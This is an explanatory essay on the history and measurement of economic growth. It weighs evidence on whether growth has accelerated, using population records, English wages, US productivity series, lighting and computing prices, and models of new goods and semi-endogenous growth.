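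### Where the ancient figures come from

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman share much of their evidence. All three rely directly or indirectly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for population since 10,000 BC. Its figures after 200 BC draw mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones on archaeology and anthropology. In a passage that Open Philanthropy reproduces, McEvedy and Jones admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

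Other historians' totals rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the historians often copied or adjusted earlier estimates. Roodman cites a database built for climate research that gives a possible error of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

The output figures are even less certain. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, a rough figure for subsistence. For dates before 1500 that Maddison did not cover, Roodman assumes output per person rose and fell with population. This leads to at least one probable mistake. Historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each, but in Roodman's series world output per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

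The older series that Hanson used instead fills the gaps by inferring income from the rate of population growth, which gives $404 for AD 1, $494 for 1000 and $512 for 1500. Most of that growth comes in the first millennium, when Maddison's figures show a slight fall. The series also includes an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000, to allow for Nordhaus's argument that standard statistics miss many improvements in the quality and variety of goods. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over those two centuries and nothing before 1800. Roodman left out the adjustment because goods had also improved before 1800, by an amount that nobody can measure.

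Filling gaps in the data by assuming steady growth can also create the pattern that a later researcher finds. Suppose output stagnated for 900 years and then doubled in a century. If only the first and last figures survive, a historian who assumes steady growth will spread the doubling over the whole millennium. If historians fill several long gaps in a row this way, each with a higher average growth rate than the last, a history of sudden bursts will look like a gently steepening curve. Kremer correctly points out that assuming steady growth within each gap counts against a strict hyperbola, but the assumption also erases the sudden jumps that would favour the rival view.

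### English productivity since 1250

English wage and population records are good enough to look for those jumps directly. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses these records to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870.

Wages alone would be misleading. English real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, but mainly because plagues killed so many people. With the same land and fewer workers, each worker produced more and employers had to pay more. To find productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues had to remove this effect. Their simplest version uses the equation

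log wage = constant + log productivity − *α* × log number of workers,

where *α* measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. The Black Death of 1348 provides an estimate of *α*, because it changed the number of workers suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had capped wages. They found that *α* was about 0.7, so a 1% fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 0.7%. Any change in wages that population cannot explain is then a change in productivity.

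Population halved between 1300 and 1450, but by 1630 both population and wages were back almost exactly to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown over those 330 years, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, population and wages began to rise together, which requires higher productivity. Productivity growth most likely began in 1600, although the simplest version of the model gives only a 59% chance that it began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

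Bouscasse and colleagues estimated three main versions of the model. The table shows average productivity growth per decade in each.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

In all three versions, productivity growth was close to zero before 1600 and rose twice afterwards. They differ on how much it rose around 1810, mainly because they treat land differently. In 1700, coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales, and most of the rest came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which need land for food, feed or forest. By 1850 energy use had grown elevenfold and coal supplied 92% of it. As production came to depend less on land, extra workers pushed wages down less, so less productivity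 growth is needed to explain why wages rose in the nineteenth century while the population was growing rapidly.

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, which is the most realistic for measuring productivity as they define it. But 5% a decade is probably too low as a measure of technological progress, because the steam engine was itself a new technology. They acknowledge that the simpler versions count the move away from land as productivity growth, and that the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. Depending on the version, growth after 1810 was between 2.5 and a little over 5 times as fast as in the two centuries before.

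The results are strong evidence against steady growth since the Middle Ages, and fairly strong evidence against a single jump from stagnation at the Industrial Revolution. They are less informative about whether growth rose in steps or continuously, because the model allows average growth to change only twice, with one change fixed at 1810. It would therefore show even a smooth acceleration as steps. In the simplest version, growth was 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810, which could be a gradual rise or noise. England also lagged behind the Netherlands for much of the seventeenth century, so some of its early growth may have been catching up.

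The estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 doesn't refute Kremer either. World population grew by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which on the English estimate of *α* implies productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues note that this is well within their margin of error. Very slow growth therefore can't be distinguished from none, even with some of the best medieval records in the world.

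## Has progress in the richest economies sped up since 1870?

Output per person in the United States has grown at much the same percentage rate since the late nineteenth century, so the best-measured period shows little sign of acceleration. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) was less steady, rising until the middle of the twentieth century and then falling. Since the Second World War, equal yearly gains have described the level of TFP better than a constant percentage growth rate.

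### A forecast from 1929

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American output per person from 1880 to 1929, then extended it to 1987. The line overshoots actual output per person in 1987 by only about 5%, despite the Depression and a world war. Growth was slightly slower after 1929, averaging 1.75% a year through 1987, compared with 1.81% from 1880 to 1929.

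The forecast succeeded partly because the period ends in 1987. Growth averaged 1.91% a year from 1950 to 1987, which implies only about 1.5% a year from 1929 to 1950. By 1987, the faster growth after 1950 had roughly offset the slower growth before it.

The exercise shows what happened to output but is weaker evidence about the underlying growth rate, because yearly growth varies so much that a run of bad luck could hide a real increase. Jones estimates that growth was 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–87 than in 1880–1929, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher, so the underlying rate could have doubled.

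Even this wide interval excludes a simple hyperbola. Output per person roughly tripled between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second, so on a hyperbola its growth rate would have tripled too, from 1.8% to about 5.6%. That rise is twice the upper limit of the interval. A gentler acceleration is harder to exclude. If growth had risen by 46% with each doubling of output per person, the rule Roodman found for total world output, it would have reached about 3.4%, a rise just inside the interval.

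Jones designed the exercise to test theories in which more schooling, investment or research permanently raises the growth rate. American adults' average schooling rose from 9.3 years in 1950 to 12.6 in 1986, and the number of researchers grew much faster, but the economy's growth rate hardly changed. Either such increases have no lasting effect on the growth rate, or something else offset them.

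Other rich countries did speed up. All 14 in Jones's sample grew faster in 1950–87 than in 1900–29, with increases ranging from 0.6 percentage points a year in Canada to 4.0 in Japan. But in 11 of them growth trended down after 1950, most steeply in Japan and Germany. Jones suggests that countries that lost factories and buildings in the war earned high returns from replacing them, and that growth slowed as they recovered. Britain fits this explanation less well, because its growth was 1.6 points higher after the war and showed no downward trend.

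### Productivity growth by decade

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for acceleration in American TFP rather than output per person, as one of several tests for an approaching growth explosion. He compared growth decade by decade from 1890 to 2014, using one series from the economist Robert Gordon and one he compiled himself. TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0% a year in 2000–14.

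The date of the peak is uncertain. Philippon cites the economic historian Alexander Field, who considers 1929–41 the most technologically progressive years in American history, and Gordon, who places much of the progress between 1928 and 1950. Electric power and the internal combustion engine were decades old by then, but factories needed that long to use them widely, and engineers needed it to perfect the inventions that built on them.

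The official figures for recent decades, from BLS, cover private business outside farming.

| Period | TFP growth a year | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–07 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–19 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–25 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Growth has picked up since 2019, but only from an unusually weak period, and it remains below its rate in 2000–07. Single years are a poor guide to the trend because growth varies so much from year to year. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page of the Federal Reserve's public database, lists TFP growth of 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025.

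Figures for 2026 so far cover only output per hour. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) notes much talk of a productivity revival, but warns that the labour data may be biased because the benchmark figures exclude unauthorised immigrants who still work. Quartz (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 0.3% in the first quarter, down from a preliminary estimate of 0.8%.

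The economic historian Mokyr (2017) argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that part of the long decline in TFP growth may be a failure of measurement. As measured, though, TFP growth is now about half what it was in the early 1950s.

### Equal amounts or equal percentages

Philippon attributes the decline in percentage growth since the 1950s to equal yearly gains, which are a smaller share of a rising total each year, rather than to a real slowdown. To test this, he imagines two forecasters in 1983 with American figures going back to 1947. George assumes a constant percentage rate, and Daniela assumes a constant yearly gain. Their curves fit the years up to 1983 about equally well, but Daniela's forecasts for 1984–2019 are much more accurate, and George's are far too high.

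The result from a single split date could be luck, so Philippon also made a new forecast each year over 1890–2019, using only the data available at the time. Ten years ahead, the typical error was 8.6% of the average level of TFP for the additive model and 10.7% for the exponential one. Twenty years ahead, the errors were 14.5% and 20.9%. After several years of fast growth, the exponential model projected compound growth that did not occur. The additive model also gave better forecasts in each of 23 countries.

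The choice of model makes a large difference to long forecasts. With a constant population, American output doubles between 2020 and 2060 in Philippon's exponential forecast, but grows by 59% in the additive one.

When TFP rises by equal amounts each year, output per hour rises by larger amounts each year, because better technology makes it worth installing more equipment. Its percentage growth still falls. This helps explain why Jones's exponential can fit output per person well while a straight line fits TFP. But the exponential fits less well now. When Philippon fitted one to about 130 years of American output per person, it missed the final level by about $8,000, or 13%.

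Over longer periods, the yearly gain in TFP that Philippon estimates jumps a few times. In the United States it more than tripled around 1930, from 0.017 to 0.057, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1. For earlier dates, he makes rough estimates of TFP from British output per person. The table converts his yearly gains into percentages for each period between jumps.

| Period | Economy | Growth a year at start | Growth a year at end |
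|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1890–1933 | United States | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Growth slows within each period and jumps at each break. Philippon links the later breaks to technologies that change many industries at once, such as electricity, and puts the chance of a new break at 0.5% to 1% a year. The British figures are rough because he had no data on hours worked. If people worked longer hours after 1650, some of the apparent growth in productivity came from extra labour.

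Philippon also argues that exponential growth has an implausible consequence. If the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, the exponential model implies that TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high, while the additive model implies that TFP would be only 10% higher. This argument relies on intuition about a hypothetical history, and it counts only against full compounding. If each advance made later ones larger, but less than proportionally, the effect would fall between the two models' estimates.

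### Two paths through the same thirty years

George and Daniela could agree about the past and disagree about the future because exponential and linear growth can fit the same record equally well. Suppose TFP starts at 100 and reaches 156.3 after thirty years. Exponential growth of 1.5% a year connects these two points, and so does a straight line that rises by 1.88 a year. If the recorded figures lie midway between the two paths, each path misses them by at most 1.2%.

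| Year | Exponential | Straight line | Exponential relative to line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | equal |
| 15 | 125.0 | 128.2 | 2.4% lower |
| 30 | 156.3 | 156.3 | equal |
| 40 | 181.4 | 175.1 | 3.6% higher |
| 50 | 210.5 | 193.8 | 8.6% higher |
| 60 | 244.3 | 212.6 | 14.9% higher |
| 90 | 381.9 | 268.9 | 42% higher |

At year 30, the exponential path implies growth of 1.5% in the following year and the linear path implies 1.2%. This 0.3-point difference is hard to see in practice because American TFP growth varies so much. A commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, an online essay about Philippon's paper, calculates that its standard deviation has been about 1.1 points since 1955.

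If these yearly shocks have lasting effects, they accumulate. After ten years of forecasting, at year 40, their combined standard deviation is about 3.5% (1.1% times the square root of ten), as large as the gap between the paths. The gap takes almost 25 years to reach two standard deviations. The ten-year wait that Philippon and his co-authors estimated in 2026 assumes that each shock disappears the next year.

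The BLS figures since 1990 cover a period not much longer than the one in the example. Growth of 0.9%, 1.3%, 0.6% and 1.0% in successive periods could reflect either a constant rate of about 0.9% or a slow decline.

### Objections to the additive model

The most serious statistical objection is that the linear model's advantage comes mostly from how it handles yearly swings in growth, rather than from the trend it describes. *Report likelihood ratios*, an online critique, finds that the American data since 1954 are about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under a simple exponential one. But the yearly swings in TFP growth, measured in percentages, have shrunk over that period. The linear model reproduces this automatically, because a swing of constant size is a smaller percentage of a higher level, while the simple exponential model does not. When the critic allowed the swings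 to shrink in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56. Someone who initially thought the models equally likely would then give the linear one a probability of only 61%.

Callum Jones (not Charles Jones) and colleagues partly answer this objection. They gave the additive model an initial probability of only 10% and updated it according to how well each model forecast American TFP ten years ahead. The probability stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and was close to 100% by 2022. It still ended close to 100% when they let the size of the shocks change between four periods. The additive model's average squared forecast error is also less than half the exponential model's, though this simpler comparison ignores the uncertainty around each forecast.

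The near-certainty is still too strong, because ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine of their ten years, and the same slowdown therefore counts against the exponential model many times. Jones and colleagues reduce the weight of the evidence to a quarter, which offsets only part of this repetition. They also acknowledge that they could not rule out a curve that steepens less than an exponential. The postwar data are good evidence that growth did not continue at a constant percentage rate, but much weaker evidence that it followed an exact straight line.

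Extra breaks can also make the wrong model fit better. A line with one break has four adjustable numbers, two more than an exponential. The commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?* simulated 133 years of exponential growth with random shocks and found that a line with one break consistently fitted better than an exponential. When *Report likelihood ratios* gave both models the same number of breaks in the long British series, the exponential came out ahead by a factor of 3,742. The critic distrusts the exact number, because the computer may not have found the best version of each model, but the result gives no support to additive growth over centuries.

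The international evidence is also weaker than the number of countries suggests. Poorer countries usually grow fast while they adopt methods from the frontier and slow down as they approach it, so a straight line would fit their data even if frontier growth were exponential. In the data from Jones and colleagues, the additive model has smaller ten-year errors in 22 of 23 countries. The exception is Greece in their table but Ireland in their text. A later version of the paper, also from 2026, limits its main claim to the United States and calls growth there "conditionally additive".

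The additive model still shows slowdowns in some economies. Philippon finds that the yearly gain, as a fraction of the 1947 US level, rose from 0.023 before 1990 to 0.027 afterwards in the United States, but fell from 0.037 to 0.016 in the euro area and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan.

### How much depends on the start date

A steady growth rate since 1880 is compatible with the earlier acceleration if its causes weakened or stopped. Mokyr compares the Industrial Revolution to a phase transition in physics, in which a whole system starts to behave differently. Before the Industrial Revolution, years of decline usually cancelled out years of growth, so part of the later increase in growth came from having fewer declines.

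The answer therefore depends on when the series starts. A series that starts in 1650 or 1800 shows a large acceleration. Growth in American output per person has barely sped up since 1880, and percentage growth in American TFP has slowed since 1950.

The choice of country also affects whether growth appears to speed up. Philippon treats Britain as the best guide to the frontier before 1914, and his figures imply that British output per person grew by about 0.9% a year between 1830 and 1914. By the end of that period, the United States was growing about twice as fast, partly because it was catching up. A series that used British data until 1914 and American data afterwards would therefore show an additional increase in growth in the early twentieth century.

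A century and a half of steady growth is also weak evidence against another jump. Philippon's breaks are 180 and 100 years apart, and he estimates that a forecaster with British data would not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850.

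## Why can the price of light fall faster and faster while total growth stays steady?

Light takes up less than 1% of spending, so even a huge fall in its price barely affects the growth of total output. Lighting has also improved far more than most other technologies. Official statistics probably understate growth, but that would explain why measured growth stayed steady only if the error had grown over time. People may also keep moving their spending to new goods, so each older good counts for less in the total just as it becomes very cheap.

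### How a price index misses a better lamp

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if the index rises too fast, measured output grows too slowly. Nordhaus found that conventional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century, or 3.6% to 3.9% a year.

*Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996) reports Nordhaus's estimate that the money price of light in 1992 was one three-hundredth of its level in 1800. A conventional price index would have wrongly shown the price rising three- to fivefold.

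The error arises partly because a conventional index follows the price of fuel. If a better lamp gives twice as much light from the same gas, the cost of light halves, but the index stays the same because the price of gas hasn't changed.

Switches between devices add to the error. Suppose gaslight costs 10 pence for 1,000 lumen-hours and electric light arrives at 5 pence. Households that switch pay half as much for their light. But when American statisticians replaced an old product with a new one, they recorded both prices in the month of the change, attributed the whole gap to a difference in quality, and then followed the price of the new product. If both prices stayed constant, the index would show no change.

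New products also enter the index late. Cars entered the American consumer price index in 1935. Video recorders entered in 1987, about a decade after they began to sell in volume. Prices often fall fastest in a product's early years. Bresnahan and Gordon cite a study of American cars which found that prices, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by about 5% a year between 1906 and 1940, and faster in the first decade.

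### Could measurement error hide an acceleration?

Nordhaus then made a more speculative estimate for everything people buy. He divided goods into three groups, ranging from food eaten at home, which has changed little, to transport, home entertainment and medical care, which technology has transformed. He assumed a low and a high yearly bias for each group. The table shows what these assumptions imply for American wages after inflation.

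| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1800–1992 | Growth a year | Implied income per head in 1800, in 1991 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 13-fold | 1.3% | $1,300 |
| Low bias | 40-fold | 1.9% | $430 |
| High bias | 190-fold | 2.8% | $90 |

The last column comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who divided average disposable income in 1991, about $17,200, by each estimate of growth. The high estimate implies an income of $90 a year in 1800. Nobody could have bought enough food with that, so the estimate cannot be right for the whole basket. Even the low estimate implies that the average American in 1800 had little more than the $400 that Roodman used as a rough figure for subsistence.

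Bresnahan and Gordon suggest another rough check, which is to imagine having $1,000 to spend from either the first Sears catalogue, of 1893, or the last, of 1993. Official indexes show prices rising more than tenfold over that century. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most people, allowing for products that did not exist in 1893, would put the rise in the cost of living at three, five or seven times. This implies that official indexes overstate inflation by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year, compared with the 0.6 and 1.4 points implied by Nordhaus's low and high estimates.

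Estimates for single products are disputed too. The economist Jerry Hausman studied sales of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios and calculated that the official index might overstate cereal prices by as much as 25% because of new varieties. A sceptic could reply that people can eat only so much, so each new cereal merely replaces another.

Some upward bias in the price index is therefore likely, but a constant bias cannot hide an acceleration. If true growth has exceeded measured growth by 0.6 percentage points every year since 1870, American output per person has grown at 2.6% a year instead of 2%. On a logarithmic chart, the line is steeper but still straight. True growth could have risen from 2% to 4% while measured growth stayed at 2% only if the bias had risen from zero to 2 points a year, which is more than the average in Nordhaus's high estimate.

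There is little sign of such a rise. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that the most fundamental inventions, such as cars, electrical machines and antibiotics, spread through the United States between about 1920 and 1965, and that later innovations have more often repackaged existing products. If so, the bias was probably largest in the mid-twentieth century. Correcting for it would raise estimated growth most in those decades and make the later slowdown look larger.

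GDP therefore remains a usable test of acceleration since 1870, even if it understates how much richer people have become. It is a less reliable measure of how much growth sped up around 1800. If goods changed less before then, GDP understated the earlier growth by less, and the true speed-up was larger than the measured one.

### Heating, power and travel

Lighting may also be a poor guide to technology in general. Fouquet (2011), in *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy*, compared it with the other main uses of energy in Britain. Between 1700 and 2000, the inflation-adjusted price of heating fell fivefold, passenger transport 12-fold, mechanical power 16-fold and freight 20-fold. The price of light fell 5,830-fold. On average, light became 2.8% cheaper each year, and the others between 0.5% and 1% cheaper.

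Heating improved so little partly because it had less room to improve. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that British homes turned 11% of the energy in their fuel into useful heat in 1800 and 86% in 2000, nearly an eightfold gain. A fire or boiler cannot exceed 100%. Lamps started so far from their physical limits that their efficiency could rise 700-fold over the same two centuries.

The next table gives annual rates of fall calculated from Fouquet and Pearson's prices. Light fell fastest between 1900 and 1950.

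| Period | Heating | Power | Passenger transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 1850–1900 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Transport improved fastest in the early nineteenth century, power in the early twentieth and heating in the late twentieth. None of their prices fell faster in every period than in the one before. If the technologies that make up an economy improve fastest at different times, total growth can stay fairly steady even as progress in each one speeds up and slows down.

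These rates are rough. Passenger travel became 200 times cheaper between 1700 and 2000 by Fouquet and Pearson's figures, but only 12 times cheaper by those in Fouquet's later paper. Some prices in the later paper cover only the energy needed to run a horse, steam engine or car, while others are fares and charges that also cover equipment and networks. Fouquet warns that mixing the two can exaggerate the fall in price when people switch to a technology priced by its energy alone. But in every version, the prices of heating, power and transport fell far less than the price of lighting.

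### The cost of computation

Computing has improved even faster than lighting. In his history of computing, Nordhaus measured how many standard calculations a machine could do per second and what they cost. His unit of speed was a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation.

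Almost all of that fall came after 1945. In 1909 the calculator maker Burroughs tested its machine and found it about six times as fast as a clerk, and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion needed an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan needed 120.

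Nordhaus's statistical estimates place the break in 1944, about when electronic machines arrived. The cost of computation then fell by about 36% a year from 1945 to 1955, but by only 19% a year from 1975 to 1985. It fell by 52% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 46% a year from 1995 to 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost kept falling rapidly after that, but more slowly from the mid-2010s. Progress therefore made one enormous jump in the 1940s and had a later burst from 1985 to 2006, rather than accelerating steadily.

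Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested six such records for acceleration. The records cover the storage, transmission and processing of information, and five begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers rejected growth at a constant percentage rate in all six. This is good evidence that information technology has sped up since the nineteenth century. It is weaker evidence that it has sped up continuously, because the test would also reject constant growth for a series that grew slowly before 1945 and then at a faster but constant rate. The researchers also question whether the past trends can last.

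### Which technologies get a long price series

Researchers tend to build long price series for technologies that have improved unusually fast. Such a series needs a service with a fixed physical unit, such as a lumen-hour or an arithmetic addition, and machines are good at supplying services of this kind. Researchers also have more reason to reconstruct the history of something that has changed dramatically. Teaching and haircuts account for a good deal of spending, but nobody would expect their prices to have fallen a thousandfold.

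Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that a technology's performance usually improves at a roughly constant percentage rate, but that this rate ranges from 3% to 65% a year across the technologies studied so far. They attribute part of the difference to how closely a machine's parts depend on one another. Engineers can improve fairly independent parts of a computer chip separately, but in machines that carry power, such as engines, a change to one part more often causes problems in another.

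The choice of which technologies to study can also make progress seem to accelerate when it has not. Suppose many technologies each improve at their own constant rate. A historian who follows the most impressive technology of each era, from steam engines to electric light to computers, may still find faster and faster progress.

The price of light is a good test of whether progress in lighting has sped up, but the price of a single service cannot show that technology as a whole has. The break around 1750 or 1800, when light began to get cheaper, is more general, because the prices of heating, power and transport in Britain also began to fall at about that time. The much faster falls in the price of light in the twentieth century are far less typical of other services.

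### How little light counts in total output

The effect of a cheaper good on total output depends on how much people spend on it. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes an estimate by Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the US that the world has spent about 0.72% of GDP on light for 300 years. The share stayed constant because people used more light as it became cheaper and as their incomes grew.

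In the twentieth century, the price of light fell by about 6.3% a year. Multiplying that by light's share of 0.72% gives a contribution of 0.045 percentage points to annual growth. In the nineteenth century, when the price fell by 2.3% a year, light contributed 0.017 points. The faster decline therefore raised total growth by about 0.03 points, which is far too little to detect when American TFP growth varies by about a percentage point from year to year. To add a whole point to growth, the price of light would have to fall by three quarters every year.

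The same arithmetic gives a modest total even over thousands of years. The price of light fell by a factor of 162,000, whose natural logarithm is 12, and 12 times 0.72% makes people about 9% richer than they would be with Babylonian lamps. Equitable Growth puts the gain at 90%, which appears to be a slip.

This calculation leaves out some of the benefits. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that electric light also saved the time people had spent trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and that cheap light made evenings more useful for work and leisure. But even if these benefits were several times as large as the direct saving, light would still add just a fraction of a percentage point to annual growth.

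Computing had a larger effect on total growth because its share of the capital stock grew. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. The same rate of improvement therefore contributed more than ten times as much to economic growth in 2000 as in 1945.

Light is a small share of spending, so it could not speed up the whole economy alone. But if the price of every good had fallen faster and faster, as the price of light did, total growth would have risen too, however small each good's share. Either most goods did not follow this pattern, as the British figures suggest, or spending moved away from those that did.

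### New goods and the movement of spending

Trammell argues that spending shifts from goods that have become abundant to newer ones that are still scarce, as in his example of food and string quartets. Anyone can now open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* online as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

To show how far this could go, Trammell built a model in which productivity in making each good rises without limit as a fixed date approaches, while total real output grows at a constant rate. The model has infinitely many goods, and each becomes free at its own date. When a good has time *i* left before that date, a worker can make 1/*i* units of it, so its price is proportional to *i*. Its productivity grows hyperbolically, doubling each time the time left halves.

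The benefit a person gets from *x* units of a good is 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, which rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. People divide their budget so that the last unit of spending on each good brings the same benefit. With the budget Trammell chose, they buy −ln *i* units of each good that has less than one unit of time left, and none of the goods further back in the line.

The formulas for spending and growth then cancel out:

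- share of spending = −4*i* ln *i*
- growth rate of the quantity bought = −1/(*i* ln *i*)
- contribution to total growth = share × growth rate = 4

Every good that people pay for contributes the same amount to growth, whether it is new and expensive or nearly free. Total growth is therefore always 4 per unit of time, or 2% a year if that unit is 200 years.

The table applies this scale to four groups of goods. Each group contains all the goods that become free in a particular year.

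| Years until free | Productivity growth a year | Growth in quantity bought a year | Share of spending | Contribution to total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.6% | 5.3% | 0.19% | 0.01 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.69% | 0.01 points |
| 20 | 5.0% | 2.2% | 0.46% | 0.01 points |
| 2 | 50% | 10.9% | 0.09% | 0.01 points |

The price of a single good would fall faster and faster, from 0.6% to 50% a year. Total output would still grow 2% every year, because 200 groups would each contribute 0.01 percentage points.

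Trammell's "tentative guess" is that something like this helps explain the steady growth of the richest economies. Before families began to have fewer children, most growth in world output came from feeding and clothing more people with much the same goods. People therefore had little reason to shift their spending to other goods, and the acceleration showed up in total output. Later growth came more from new kinds of goods. Trammell also cites evidence that important types of goods have first taken a rising share of spending, then a falling share once people had nearly enough of them.

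### The case against relying on the new-goods model

The result depends on three strong assumptions about preferences. The first is that everyone has the same tastes, and the second is that there is a limit to how much benefit anyone can get from a good. The third is that the benefits of different goods add up, so having more of one good never makes another more or less useful. Electric light violates the third assumption because it makes books more useful in the evening.

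The most important factor is a limit on how much people can benefit from a good. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell gives an example without such a limit, in which the benefit from a good grows with the logarithm of its quantity. The quantity doubles every year, but GDP grows by just 1.5% a year because the good takes only 1/67 of spending and the only other good does not grow. Because that share stays constant, if the first good grew ever faster, GDP growth would rise too, by 1/67 as much. GDP growth can stay steady permanently while one good's growth accelerates only if that good's share of spending keeps falling.

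Evidence on whether light's share of income has fallen is mixed. Tsao's constant share for the world fits the logarithmic case, but British figures look more like Trammell's model. Multiplying Fouquet and Pearson's prices by the amount of light people used gives spending of about £0.4 billion in 1850, £3.0 billion in 1900, £2.5 billion in 1950 and £2.2 billion in 2000, all in year-2000 pounds. Incomes rose nearly fourfold between 1950 and 2000, so the share of income spent on energy for light fell by more than three quarters. Fouquet and Pearson speculate that demand for light was nearing saturation.

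In comments on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel objects that the surprising behaviour of GDP comes almost entirely from the assumed preferences and has little to do with new goods, because the same thing happens if the slow-growing good was always available but nobody wanted it yet. Riedel sees this as a version of Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and slow total growth. Trammell accepts much of this and agrees that benefits do not simply add up in practice, but replies that new technology can also create slow-growing goods that people could not otherwise have bought.

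The model also assumes the steadiness it is supposed to explain. Output grows at a constant rate because goods become free at a constant pace. If two groups of goods became free every year instead of one, measured growth would double to 4%. The model shows how the price of each good can fall faster and faster without speeding up GDP growth, but it doesn't explain why goods would become free at the same pace for 150 years.

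Most technologies also don't behave like the goods in the model. Basnet and Magee find that performance usually improves at a constant rate, and in Britain the prices of power and transport fell more slowly after 1950 than before. Trammell's broader point doesn't depend on explosive growth, since measured growth falls whenever spending shifts towards slower-growing goods. This shift probably happens to some extent, but nobody has shown that its effect was large enough to cancel a general acceleration.

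If Trammell is right, steady GDP growth is only weak evidence that technological progress hasn't sped up. It shows only that output of the goods people spend most on today is growing no faster than output of the goods they spent most on in the past did. A better test would follow many goods over a long period, including goods people no longer spend much on, and check whether their prices fell faster as their shares of spending shrank.

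## How does semi-endogenous growth theory explain both the acceleration and the steadiness?

Semi-endogenous growth theory explains both patterns with one equation, in which technology keeps growing only if research input keeps growing. For most of history, new ideas allowed the land to feed more people, and more people found more ideas, so both grew faster and faster. When families stopped having more children as they grew richer, this feedback ended and growth became steadier. The theory also implies that growth in the richest countries will slow, because most American growth since 1950 came from sources that cannot keep rising.

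### One idea can serve everyone

A carpenter can make a right angle by building a triangle with sides of three, four and five units. As Jones and Romer point out, only one carpenter at a time can use a measuring tape, but every carpenter in the world can use this method at once. Economists call goods like this method nonrival.

The economist Paul Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in 1990, in work that later won him a Nobel Prize. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains why it matters. A firm can double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and number of workers. It doesn't need a second design, so if it also improves the design, output more than doubles. Because any number of factories can share one design, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person.

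### From research to growth

The idea production function gives the number of new ideas that researchers find:

new ideas per year = *θR*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*φ*</sup>

*R* is research input, which economists often measure by the number of researchers. *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity it makes possible, and the constant *θ* sets the scale.

The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, sets it at 3/4, so twice as many researchers find only 68% more ideas.

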